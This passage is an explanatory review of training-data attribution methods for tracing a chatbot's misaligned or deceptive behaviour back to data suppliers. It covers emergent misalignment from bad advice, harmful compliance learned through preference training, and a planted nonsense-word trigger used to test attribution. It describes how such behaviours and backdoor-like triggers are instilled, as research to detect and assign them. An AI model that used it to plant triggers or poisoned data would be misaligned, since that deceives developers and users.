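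To get a gradient for the behaviour, the team took ten of the misaligned model's answers to each question and weighted each answer by how far its score was from the average for that question. Good and bad answers then counted in opposite directions, so the influence scores reflected what made an answer harmful, not just features the answers shared, such as being in English or giving advice. The team ranked the training examples, removed a fifth of them and retrained. They did this twelve times for each filter, using four random starting points and three orderings of the data. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

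| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | 45% |
| Without a random 20% | 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Without the 20% rated most harmful | 45% |
| Without the 20% rated least harmful | 47% |

The harmfulness ratings came from WildGuard, a program that detects harmful requests and answers. These ratings predicted the results of retraining less well than influence did. The length of an example and the model's loss on it predicted almost nothing. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity.

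The highest-scoring examples tend to be blatantly wrong. One tells a customer service worker to explain a three-year career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest-scoring examples recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. But when the team had a language model rate examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities, the ratings matched influence only moderately and were less useful than influence scores for choosing training data. The team could not say what makes an example influential.

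Removing the most influential fifth was a poor fix, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. In the team's tests with small amounts of data, training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, produced about as much misalignment as training on all 5,900. The threshold of roughly 300 in the case of Alder and Birch comes from this result. An engineer would therefore have to remove nearly all of the bad advice to prevent the behaviour.

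A single pass through the most influential 1% of the data was not enough, but repeating those 59 examples until training took as many steps as with the full data set produced most of the misalignment. So whether a supplier's bad examples are enough to cause misalignment depends partly on how often the developer repeats them.

### Influence and blame

An example can have little influence and still be a cause. After training on only the least influential fifth of the career advice, the model still gave bad career advice nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of it. Training on the least influential 5% (295 examples) was enough to make about 20% of its answers to the broader questions misaligned, up from less than 5% before any bad advice. If the outcome to explain is a misalignment rate of at least 15%, these examples are a sufficient set, so at least some of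 them pass the NESS test. Influence measures what an example adds to all the others, but an example can pass the NESS test by being necessary in a smaller set. The 59 examples with the lowest scores may have caused almost none of the misalignment, because even many repetitions of them barely misaligned the model.

An example's influence also varies by model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the ranking with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. For the car advice, most pairs of models agreed moderately, with rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. Olmo's own scores worked better for filtering its training data than most other models' scores.

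A supplier that sold one file to two developers could therefore have a large share of the blame for one chatbot and a small share for the other, even if both misled people equally often. The supplier has no way to predict this. Even for the same model, results from two training runs with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85, so chance also affects the ranking.

A negative influence doesn't show that a supplier is innocent either. Misalignment rose when the team removed the least influential fifth of the examples, so those examples had been keeping it down. Hazel's true corrections had the same effect in the earlier case, but these examples were wrong advice. Perhaps they diluted the worst advice with milder errors. Their supplier could truthfully say that the chatbot would have been worse without them, even though they would have corrupted an honest model.

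A method can also be better at recognizing bad advice without being better at finding the advice that matters. In one test, the team trained on an even mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard scored 0.9998 out of 1 at telling the two apart, while EK-FAC scored 0.917, but filtering by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more. An investigator who wants to know who supplied wrong advice should read the files. Influence scores help identify which parts of that advice had the most effect.

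### Why the scores do not add up

Blame usually falls on companies, so an investigator would want to combine the scores of all the examples a company supplied. The formula allows the scores to be added because it assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else changes, but in practice adding them works only when the changes are small.

In the toy model, removing all 50 pieces of bad advice changes the trained value from 5 to 0. That is twice the change of −2.5 estimated by multiplying the effect of removing one piece, −0.05, by 50. The estimate is too small because each removal leaves fewer examples in the average, so each remaining one has more weight and the next removal has a bigger effect.

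*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that fixed scores cannot describe interchangeable sources. Let *a* and *b* be 1 if Alder and Birch delivered their data and 0 if they did not. The chatbot misleads people if *a* + *b* − *ab* equals 1, which happens when at least one of them delivered. Adding either delivery to clean data corrupts the model, which suggests a score of 1 each and a total of 2. Removing either delivery from the full data has no effect, which suggests a score of 0 each and a total of 0. The true joint effect is 1. Someone investigating a released model starts from the full data, so their total is likely to be too low.

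Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found this kind of error in real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained simple classifiers on five data sets, including one for detecting spam, and removed 1,700 groups of similar or influential examples from each. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The summed scores usually understated the effect of removing a group, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, which is a reason to keep adding scores. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), likewise concludes that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' effects.

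A good ranking can show which supplier mattered most, but dividing compensation requires the sizes of the effects. Koh and colleagues also proved that the agreement need not hold in general, and their classifiers were far simpler than a language model. In a separate case study, they calculated each crowdworker's total influence and found it was unrelated to how many examples the worker had written for a language data set. This is a problem for dividing blame by the number of bad examples, as the index for equal units does, because that assumes the examples are interchangeable.

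Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of examples in a group, based on whether the two push the model's behaviour in similar directions. Near-duplicates get a large positive correction, and examples that work against each other get a negative one. In tests on groups of very similar examples, the method ranked the groups more accurately than simple addition in all six combinations of data set and small model, and raised the correlation with real retraining by as much as 0.67.

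Overlap also hurt results when Heo and colleagues chose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. The examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57% over seven tasks, compared with 63% for randomly chosen examples, apparently because the top examples were too similar. With the correction, the average rose to 67%.

Heidari and colleagues instead fit a formula to the results of actual training runs on many subsets of the data, allowing for interactions among several groups. In an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some interchangeable and others needed together, they trained on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets. Their method predicted the results for other subsets with 89% less error than fixed scores did. The improvement was much smaller in a less artificial test, fine-tuning a Qwen model on facts about sport and music, where their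 method explained 67% of the variation in results and fixed scores explained 58%. The fitted formula also gives estimated Shapley values without further training, so a developer that can do a thousand small fine-tuning runs would not need to add up influences.

Redundancy can make even the individual scores unreliable. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. When each fact appeared in a single document, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time, and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 10% of the right ones, and EK-FAC's included 45%. This would be a serious problem for anyone tracing a popular error, such as the claim about antibiotics, because such errors appear in many documents. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to averaging over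 whole documents, when only a few words in each carry the fact. In these tests, using the log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document largely solved the problem.

### Looking inside the model

Influence functions usually start from particular answers, so they can select training examples that share an answer's vocabulary but not its harmfulness. Kowal and colleagues asked a misaligned model how to get revenge, and its answer mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced that answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cookery.

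Their alternative, Concept Influence, uses a direction in the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process text. Earlier research had found directions that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Concept Influence replaces ∇φ in the formula with the gradient of how active such a direction is. For the revenge answer, it found training examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

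Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four data sets that were half good and half bad, including medical advice and mathematics with mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and measured how "evil" and sycophantic they were. Concept Influence was more effective than ordinary influence functions throughout. It was no faster, taking about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples. A simplified version called Vector Filter, which only checks how closely an example's activations match the direction, took less than one minute. Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in the data set of mathematical mistakes.

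Vector Filter measures how closely a training example resembles a trait before fine-tuning, but does not estimate what would happen without that example. It may be good enough for cleaning data, but in a dispute over blame, a supplier could fairly object that an example can resemble the harm without causing it. Answering that objection requires retraining without the examples.

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this with real preference data in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They studied OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Preference training had made it more willing to fulfil harmful requests with formatting instructions, such as a request to spread false information about a competitor in a message of no more than 50 words. They collected 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and obeyed afterwards, and averaged the differences in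 activations between the refusal and the compliant response. They then looked for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way.

Removing the 30,000 closest matches from about 378,000 pairs and repeating preference training reduced the behaviour by 63%, although filtering with probes has failed to remove sycophantic agreement. The method beat both a gradient-based method and ratings by GPT-5-mini, except when few pairs were removed. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the alternatives.

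Two further tests help show who contributed to the behaviour. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer obeyed a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels on these pairs, while leaving the answers unchanged, reduced the behaviour by 78%. Much of the contribution therefore came from the choice of which answer to prefer, not just from the models that wrote the answers. Twenty models had generated the data, and removing all the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. This result measures the four models' combined contribution, but not each one's share.

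Removing an example may also change behaviours other than the one under investigation. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) found in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* that a single training pair about refusing harmful requests often affected several internal features, including unintended ones.

Filtering does not always work. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven general habits, such as using bold type and telling people that their feelings are valid. They scored the examples using EK-FAC, probes, activations and a language model judge. Removing the top-scoring 10% generally did no better than removing a random 10%, except for refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings", yet the model kept using the phrase as often as before.

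The methods did better when Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the full mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the data at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, and removing the half that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it to 12.2%. Using a probe to choose which half to remove lowered it to 2.7%, and using the judge lowered it to zero. EK-FAC was much less useful on this data than on Paulo and colleagues' mixture of good and bad advice, so its success there may not carry over to other data.

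Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the general habits were already in the model before fine-tuning, as part of a helpful-assistant character that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. In support of this, all seven habits appeared to some extent even when they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems, though refusals did not increase. If a deceptive habit arose in the same way, removing any one supplier's fine-tuning examples would not remove it, and an investigator would have to search the much larger set of text from earlier training for its source.

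## A behaviour with a known cause: checking the attribution methods

A supplier accused on the basis of an influence score can ask how anyone knows the score is right. With ordinary training data, nobody knows which examples caused a behaviour, so the scores cannot be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a behaviour themselves, then testing whether an attribution method finds the training samples that caused it.

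### A nonsense word and a nonsense reply

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to reply with "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the connection, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning followed. At each step the model wrote four answers to each of four prompts, and training strengthened the answers that earned more reward than others to the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, Nautiyal's software, BehaviorTrace, picked about half of the answers at random and gave a large bonus to those containing "QZXBT". The answers that got the bonus are the known causes. The model wrote them itself, so in a real case they would lead an investigator to whoever set the reward.

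Retraining confirmed that the bonus mattered. Nautiyal trained models with three random seeds and asked each one 20 test questions containing "frobnitz". Leaving out the answers that had earned the bonus lowered the number of replies containing "QZXBT" by seven, three and six out of 20. Leaving out the same number of other answers, chosen at random, did not change the number in any run. In the first run, about 65% of replies still contained "QZXBT" without the bonus-earning answers. This was because of the ten fine-tuning examples, so whoever supplied those was also a cause. These checks used an earlier set of runs that closely matched the main ones, except that the bonus lasted throughout training.

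### Four times better than chance

Nautiyal then tested whether three attribution methods (gradient similarity, TracIn and a simplified TRAK) could pick out the known causes. Each method ranked all the answers. If there were k known causes, the method's score was the proportion of its top k answers that were known causes. The table gives the range of scores over the three main runs.

| Ranking | All training steps | Early steps with a gradient above zero |
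|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 39–42% | 46–48% |
| Gradient size alone | 39–42% | 45–47% |
| Random order | 8–10% | 44–48% |

Over all the steps, the methods did more than four times as well as chance, but so did ranking the answers by the size of their gradients, which doesn't take "QZXBT" into account. Gradient size works because this kind of reinforcement learning depends only on differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. If all four answers earn the same reward, they add nothing to the gradient. A bonus that goes to only some of the answers creates a difference, so steps with a bonus tend to have larger gradients.

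The methods identified the steps at which the model was learning, but not which answers taught it the habit. In the early steps with a gradient above zero, nearly half of the answers were known causes, and no method ranked the answers noticeably better than chance. BehaviorTrace recorded only one gradient for all 16 answers in each step, so no method could have done much better.

In a dispute, this could put the blame on the wrong company. Suppose one company set the bonus and another supplied hard arithmetic problems, which the model solved only some of the time. The arithmetic would also produce large gradients. An expert could truthfully testify that the method does four times as well as chance and still have no evidence that the arithmetic taught the model to say "QZXBT".

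### Familiar wording and changing verdicts

Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each answer within a step to tell them apart. The training logs held only hashes (short codes computed from the text), so a saved copy of each model had to generate new answers. The test measured how often a method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above an answer to the same prompt without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

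In the third run, gradient direction scored 67%. Gradient size scored 72%, as did ranking the answers by the probability the model assigned to their wording, which Nautiyal calls fluency. By that point in training, at least 82% of the answers contained "QZXBT". The model assigned a low probability to answers without it, so an answer's fluency almost matched whether it showed the habit. A method that only detects familiar wording would therefore seem to detect the habit. If a chatbot had learned to recommend antibiotics for influenza, such a method could blame a supplier of accurate leaflets written in the chatbot's usual style and miss the badly written page that caused the error.

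After Nautiyal adjusted for fluency, gradient direction scored 49%, 62% and 63% in the three runs, and gradient size scored 73%, 52% and 74%. Someone who studied only one run could have concluded that direction is useless or that it works, depending on the run. When the same saved model from the second run wrote a new set of answers, the score for direction fell from 62% to 53%, too close to chance (50%) to count. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not do so in any run. The habit also varied, with the three models giving the nonsense reply to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test questions despite identical settings.

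One signal did appear in all three runs. The gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's real answers. The similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It disappeared or became negative when Nautiyal built the target by putting "QZXBT" at the start of a reply. In the gradient for a whole answer, the many other words obscure this signal. This fits Yu and colleagues' results with invented facts. Investigators may therefore do better to score phrases than whole documents, but Nautiyal leaves open whether this would work for sycophancy, which can be spread over an entire answer.

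The study has one author and tested one small model with one training algorithm and one planted word. A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the known causes without any gradients, but a text search would not work as well for misleading medical advice. Nautiyal also tried only gradient similarity on the separate answers, and other training algorithms may not have the same problem with gradient size. The study doesn't give a general failure rate for attribution, but it is a reason to distrust any score that nobody has compared with these simple alternatives.

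Reinforcement learning is also a hard case because each version of the model produces the next batch of training samples, so removing one sample changes the later ones (*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, 2026). In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found samples in a simulated moon-landing task that looked harmful at first but improved the landings in the long run. Their method accounts for later training, but on two simulated robots its scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining.

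### Chance in the retraining test

Retraining is the best check on an attribution, but it is noisy too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on many random subsets of the same data, several times each. They divided the variation due to chance by the variation due to the choice of data. This ratio, λ, was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a language classifier and 0.39 for a version of GPT-2. If ρ is the true correlation between a method's predictions and the effects of changing the data, then a check with *R* training runs per subset will show a correlation of about

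ρ / √(1 + λ/*R*)

For the image classifier, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, it would score 0.85 and 0.96. Vary and colleagues show that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

Chance also makes it harder to say who contributed more. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, imagine two harmful training examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing the other raises it by 1 point, but only in one training run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer that trains once will probably notice only the reliable effect, while one that trains many times and keeps the best model will care more about the rare one. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, look for examples that change the range of possible results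 without necessarily changing the average.

Panda and colleagues propose measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell whether it was used in training. They planted 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden in fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth of the data that their method ranked as most influential contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for a standard gradient method. That is a real improvement, but a fifth of the data is still a lot to search, and it may leave out more than a third of the planted instructions.

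### Data that only looks guilty

Gradients can also reflect the form of an answer more than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five tests in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. Gradients from different tests in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, while those from the same questions in clearly different formats had a similarity of about zero. An investigator who used multiple-choice questions to measure deception could therefore rank a supplier of honest multiple-choice exercises above a supplier of false medical essays. Kim and colleagues did not retrain any models, and they accept that data in the matching format can improve test scores, so format may sometimes be part of the cause.

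Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, did retrain. They taught a model to make predictions from tables of data, using 5,000 artificial tasks, and recorded how they generated each one. Some tasks contained a misleading shortcut. When the team looked for the source of the model's behaviour on shortcut problems, the top 5% of TracIn's ranking contained 1.81 times the usual share of shortcut tasks, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest reduced performance by 0.030 more than removing random shortcut tasks did, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.023 for TracIn. The gap is small, but as with WildGuard and EK-FAC, the method that was better at spotting suspicious data was not better at finding the data that affected the model.

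In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) distinguish searching for a document that supports an answer from the causal question of what training on that document did to the model. They studied the search problem by training nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, together with rewritten versions and decoys on the same subjects that lacked the key facts. The best ordinary text search put a true source among its top ten results 37% of the time. A ranking program that had learned to reject decoys found one in its top ten 52% of the time.

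### Twelve methods, several answers

If different methods pointed to the same data, their agreement might make up for the weaknesses of each. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate text-comparison models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five data sets and used each method to score 1,000 documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

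Methods from the same family often treated the same documents as similar, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Rankings from different families agreed little, and those from gradients and text-comparison models were practically unrelated. Even within the gradient family, the rankings from simple gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible correlation.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. However, their predictor could learn to reverse a ranking, so two methods that ranked the documents in opposite orders might still pass this test.

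They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim, even if other methods don't support it. Alder's expert might use shared words while Birch's expert uses gradients, and each might blame the other's company. Agreement between two gradient methods adds little support, since both draw on the same information. The comparison also doesn't show which method was right, because it did not include retraining without the blamed documents.

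### Before a score counts as evidence

Nautiyal ends with a checklist for researchers. Together with the other experiments, it suggests what a court or regulator should ask for before an attribution counts against a supplier:

- The method finds planted causes in a similar model, and does so better than gradient size, fluency or answer format alone.
- The investigator looks for the cause of the false statement as it appears in real answers, and the recorded gradients cover the parameters involved. An early version of Nautiyal's software covered only about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and missed "QZXBT" entirely.
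- Retraining without the supplier's data reduces the deception by more than retraining without the same amount of comparable data.
- The result holds over several training runs and several sets of answers.
- The expert chooses the method before seeing the results and reports every method tried.

An attribution that meets these conditions is good evidence that a supplier's data made a difference. But in a case like that of Alder and Birch, failing the retraining test does not clear a supplier. An investigator would also have to remove both deliveries together and add each one separately to clean data.

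The developer usually controls what this work requires. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) list seven things to which the parties to AI lawsuits have unequal access: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They describe a trap in which claimants must justify a request for evidence with facts that only the evidence could provide. In 21 of 24 disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials, courts declined to order disclosure of its source code. When a court did order disclosure for a similar program, an audit found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

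Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A claimant who cannot inspect a model's internals might learn as much by querying it many times and studying user logs. That could show that a chatbot misleads people. But tracing the deception to a supplier by retraining the model requires the training data, which a developer may have deleted before anyone sues.

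## An image model and 744 artists: when removing anyone changes nothing

Influence functions and similar methods give only estimates, which can be poor. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided estimates by building image models from which they could remove any contributor's data exactly. When a model had enough training data, removing any one image, person or artist often left its output nearly unchanged. They conclude that no single contributor is responsible for such an output.

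The experiments used diffusion models, the type behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps. These experiments involve no deception, but they raise the same question as Alder's defence: did a contributor help to cause a result that would have been the same without that contributor?

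### Removing an artist without retraining

Testing each of the 744 artists by retraining would take 744 new models. Dai and Gifford instead trained a small group of models, called an ensemble, and averaged their predictions at every step. Each model was trained on only part of the data, usually about half. They removed an artist by switching off every model trained on that artist's work.

Removing one artist must not remove another by accident, so the researchers assigned each artist to a different combination of models, all of the same size. With four models, for example, there are six possible pairs. Suppose Ann's work is in models 1 and 2 and Ben's is in models 1 and 3. Switching off models 1 and 2 removes Ann's work completely, but Ben's is still in model 3. Because no two artists share the same pair, every other artist keeps at least one model. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and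 Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports an ensemble of 24 models for the 744 artists. There are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12 models out of 24, far more than 744 artists need.

Switching off half the ensemble also changes how much the other artists' work influences the image, so some of the change in an image may not come from the missing artist. If the image still stays the same, the model very likely did not need that artist's work.

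### How far an image can move

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed each contributor in turn and generated the image again from the same random noise. The counterfactual radius is the distance between the original and the version that differs from it most. A small radius means no single removal makes much difference. They measured distance both by comparing pixels and by using OpenCLIP, a program that represents a picture's content as a list of numbers.

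Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, faces and art. Each contributor was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the pictures of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. The average radius fell as the training set grew, following an inverse power law: each tenfold increase in data divides the radius by about the same factor. They call this pattern attribution decay. The fitted law accounted for 85% of the variation in pixel distance and 59% of the variation in OpenCLIP distance.

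They also checked that the ensembles had not created the pattern. They trained 1,282 ordinary models on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, including one for each digit left out, and the radius was again smaller for the larger set. The decay might have occurred because a single image is a smaller part of a larger set, so in another test they divided the digits into 96 blocks and removed one block at a time. The radius still fell. It also fell in models that follow text prompts, and when every image appeared equally often in training.

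To look for images that no removal changes at all, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (fewer than one in 250) stayed identical whichever contributor they removed. The contributors were 190 random blocks of about 316 digits each. Each block had been used to train only about two of the ensemble's 20 models, so removing it left most of the models in use. Because unchanged images were so rare, the word "often" in the paper's title depends on images that change slightly.

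The paper opens with a portrait and the versions of it that the model would have produced if each of the 744 artists in turn had been left out of its training data. They all look much alike. The model was trained on only 1,336 images. Removing Robert Campin's work from that training data significantly changed a different image, so an average radius can't settle a dispute about a particular picture.

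### The painting it most resembles

The obvious way to trace a generated picture is to find the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing that image, or all the work of the artist who made it, and generating the picture again. If the new picture still most resembled the same source, they counted the original attribution as false, because the model could produce the resemblance without training on that source.

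Some matches change by chance no matter which source is removed, and the false attribution rate corrects for this. It is the share of matches that remain after the named source is removed, divided by the share that remain after a random other source is removed. If these shares were 60% and 80%, the rate would be 75%.

The rate rose as the training sets grew. In the model trained on 1,336 artworks, the picture that changed without Campin's work was closest to *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, another picture was closest to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing everything by Jones left the picture largely the same. The 2024 version of the paper also found that in large data sets, removing the most similar source changed a picture little more than removing a random one.

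Resemblance is therefore poor evidence of cause, but "false attribution" is a misleading name when sources overlap. In the Alder and Birch case, the test would count an attribution to either supplier as false. The test shows that the model could draw the landscape without Jones's painting, but not whether that painting was one of many that taught the model to draw such landscapes or had no effect at all.

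### Unnecessary or uncaused

Dai and Gifford define an output as attributable to a contributor if leaving out that contributor would have changed it. This is the but-for test, and their conclusion follows directly from it. But they also describe a small radius as evidence of "causal independence" from each contributor. Dai makes the same inference in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), arguing that data whose removal changes nothing did not affect the output. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* went further and reported that it is impossible to draw a causal link between a particular work and a generated image.

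Under the NESS test, which asks whether a contributor was a necessary element of a sufficient set, causal independence does not follow, because some of the training images must have been causes. If we keep the noise and the training method fixed, and count any picture close enough to the original as the same picture, the full training set was sufficient to produce it. We can then remove images one at a time for as long as the picture stays the same, stopping when removing any further image would change it. Some images must remain, because a model with no training images could not draw a portrait. The remaining images are together sufficient, and each is necessary to the set. They are therefore all causes, even if none of them was necessary when the model had the full data.

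This argument does not prove that all 744 artists were causes. Removing the images in a different order might leave different artists, and some artists might not be left in any order. Finding out which ones could be left would require removing artists in groups, which Dai and Gifford did not do.

There is evidence that large sets of images can replace each other. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two models on sets of about 100,000 faces with no image in common (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). Starting from the same noise, the models produced nearly identical new faces. Either set was enough, just as either Alder's or Birch's delivery was. If a single model had learned from both sets, removing either one would presumably have changed little. By Dai and Gifford's reasoning, the face would then be independent of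 each half of the data, even though it could only have come from that data.

Two later studies qualify this evidence. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the two models disagreed more when the starting image contained little noise, so each set may be enough for the face but not for its finest details. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), Emmerling, Günther and Kappel found that the agreement depends on reusing the random noise the software adds at each step. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.91 with the same added noise and 0.02 with different noise. Even when each model was trained on just 500 butterfly pictures, the models produced very similar images if they shared this noise. Dai and Gifford also reuse the noise, so part of the stability they measured may come from that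 reuse.

The best defence of their reading is that causes of this kind are not worth naming. If the 162,770 images in their largest training set were interchangeable, each would have a Shapley value of about 0.0006% of the output. Compensation of $1,000 split among a billion such images would come to a ten-thousandth of a cent each. The shares would also be the same for every picture the model produced, so all we could learn from them about a particular picture is how many images the model was trained on. Someone who asks where a picture came from may find "nobody in particular" a more useful answer than a list of a billion causes.

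That is a good reason not to trace single pictures to single images, but it is about how useful the shares are and doesn't show that the images weren't causes. It also assumes that the contributors are small and alike. A contributor's share in how a model behaves overall may still be useful. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, estimate Shapley values for whole contributors to properties such as the demographic diversity of all the faces a model generates. They save computation by shrinking the model and briefly fine-tuning it on each combination of contributors, instead of retraining it from scratch. The same approach would suit a chatbot's rate of false answers better than any single answer.

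### From one image to all the artists

Dai and Gifford point out that treating the whole training set as one contributor could avoid attribution decay, since every output depends on it. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that if every artist joined a lawsuit and all the art were removed, the model would not exist. The artists as a group therefore pass the but-for test even when no single artist does, so removal starts to matter at some group size between one artist and all of them.

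Whether removing data changes a model's output depends on what the data contains as well as how much is removed. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' results suggest that even a random half of a large collection of faces may be replaceable. But when Dai and Gifford removed all the images of one kind, such as every example of one digit, the model usually produced that kind less often, although it had lost only about a tenth of its data. A vendor that supplied a random half of the training data might therefore make no difference to an output, while a vendor that supplied far less data, but all the medical conversations, might be a but-for cause of a chatbot's medical errors.

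In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues looked for groups of images that matter together. They adjusted a model to forget a generated picture and recorded which training images it then handled worse. When they removed the highest-ranked images from a set of about 100,000 and retrained from scratch, the model could no longer reproduce the picture. Dai and Gifford accept that this kind of group attribution remains possible. Group attribution is less helpful for dividing blame, because a group's images may come from many different owners.

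A curator who supplied a large block of the training images is easier to hold to account. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) estimates that text-to-image models need 200 to 600 images of a person or art style to imitate it. Suppose the threshold for one painter is 400 and the training data contains 1,000 pictures in her style, 700 from one curator and 300 from scattered websites. The model could still imitate her if any one picture were removed, but not if all of the curator's were, because only 300 would remain. The curator was therefore a but-for cause of the imitation, though no single picture was.

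The threshold also casts doubt on how much we can learn from the experiments with artists. Dai and Gifford's larger art model learned from 50,000 works by 2,108 artists, or about 24 works each. If it needed anything like 200 examples to imitate an artist, it could not have imitated most of these, so removing one would make little difference. Removing a famous painter with thousands of images in a commercial data set might matter much more.

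It is also unclear what removing an artist means. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, the image-licensing specialist Paul Melcher objects that deleting a file does not delete the work, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Dai similarly told Yavuz that even without David Hockney's own pictures, a model might learn to draw something like his *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and glimpses of the painting in other images. However, the parodies would not exist if Hockney had never painted it.

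This matters for false claims too. Suppose one website invents the claim that antibiotics cure influenza and thousands of others copy it. Deleting the original page from a chatbot's training data would change almost nothing. But if the website had never published the claim, the copies would not exist, and the chatbot might never have learned it. An investigator who tests only the effect of deleting the page would miss the website's contribution.

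### Larger collections, text and copies

Commercial image models may learn from about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as Dai and Gifford's largest ensemble did. If the power law still holds at that scale, single contributors will matter even less to these models. In 2024, Dai and Gifford extrapolated to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see. But nobody has removed contributors in this way from a model trained on that many images, and attributability decayed at different rates for digits and for clothing.

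It is still unclear whether the result holds for language models. Dai and Gifford suspect that it does, because they think attribution decays when the same features appear many times in the training data, whatever the kind of model. If they are right, removing duplicates would make outputs easier to attribute. The experiments on bad advice are consistent with their view, since a small random sample did about as much damage as the full data.

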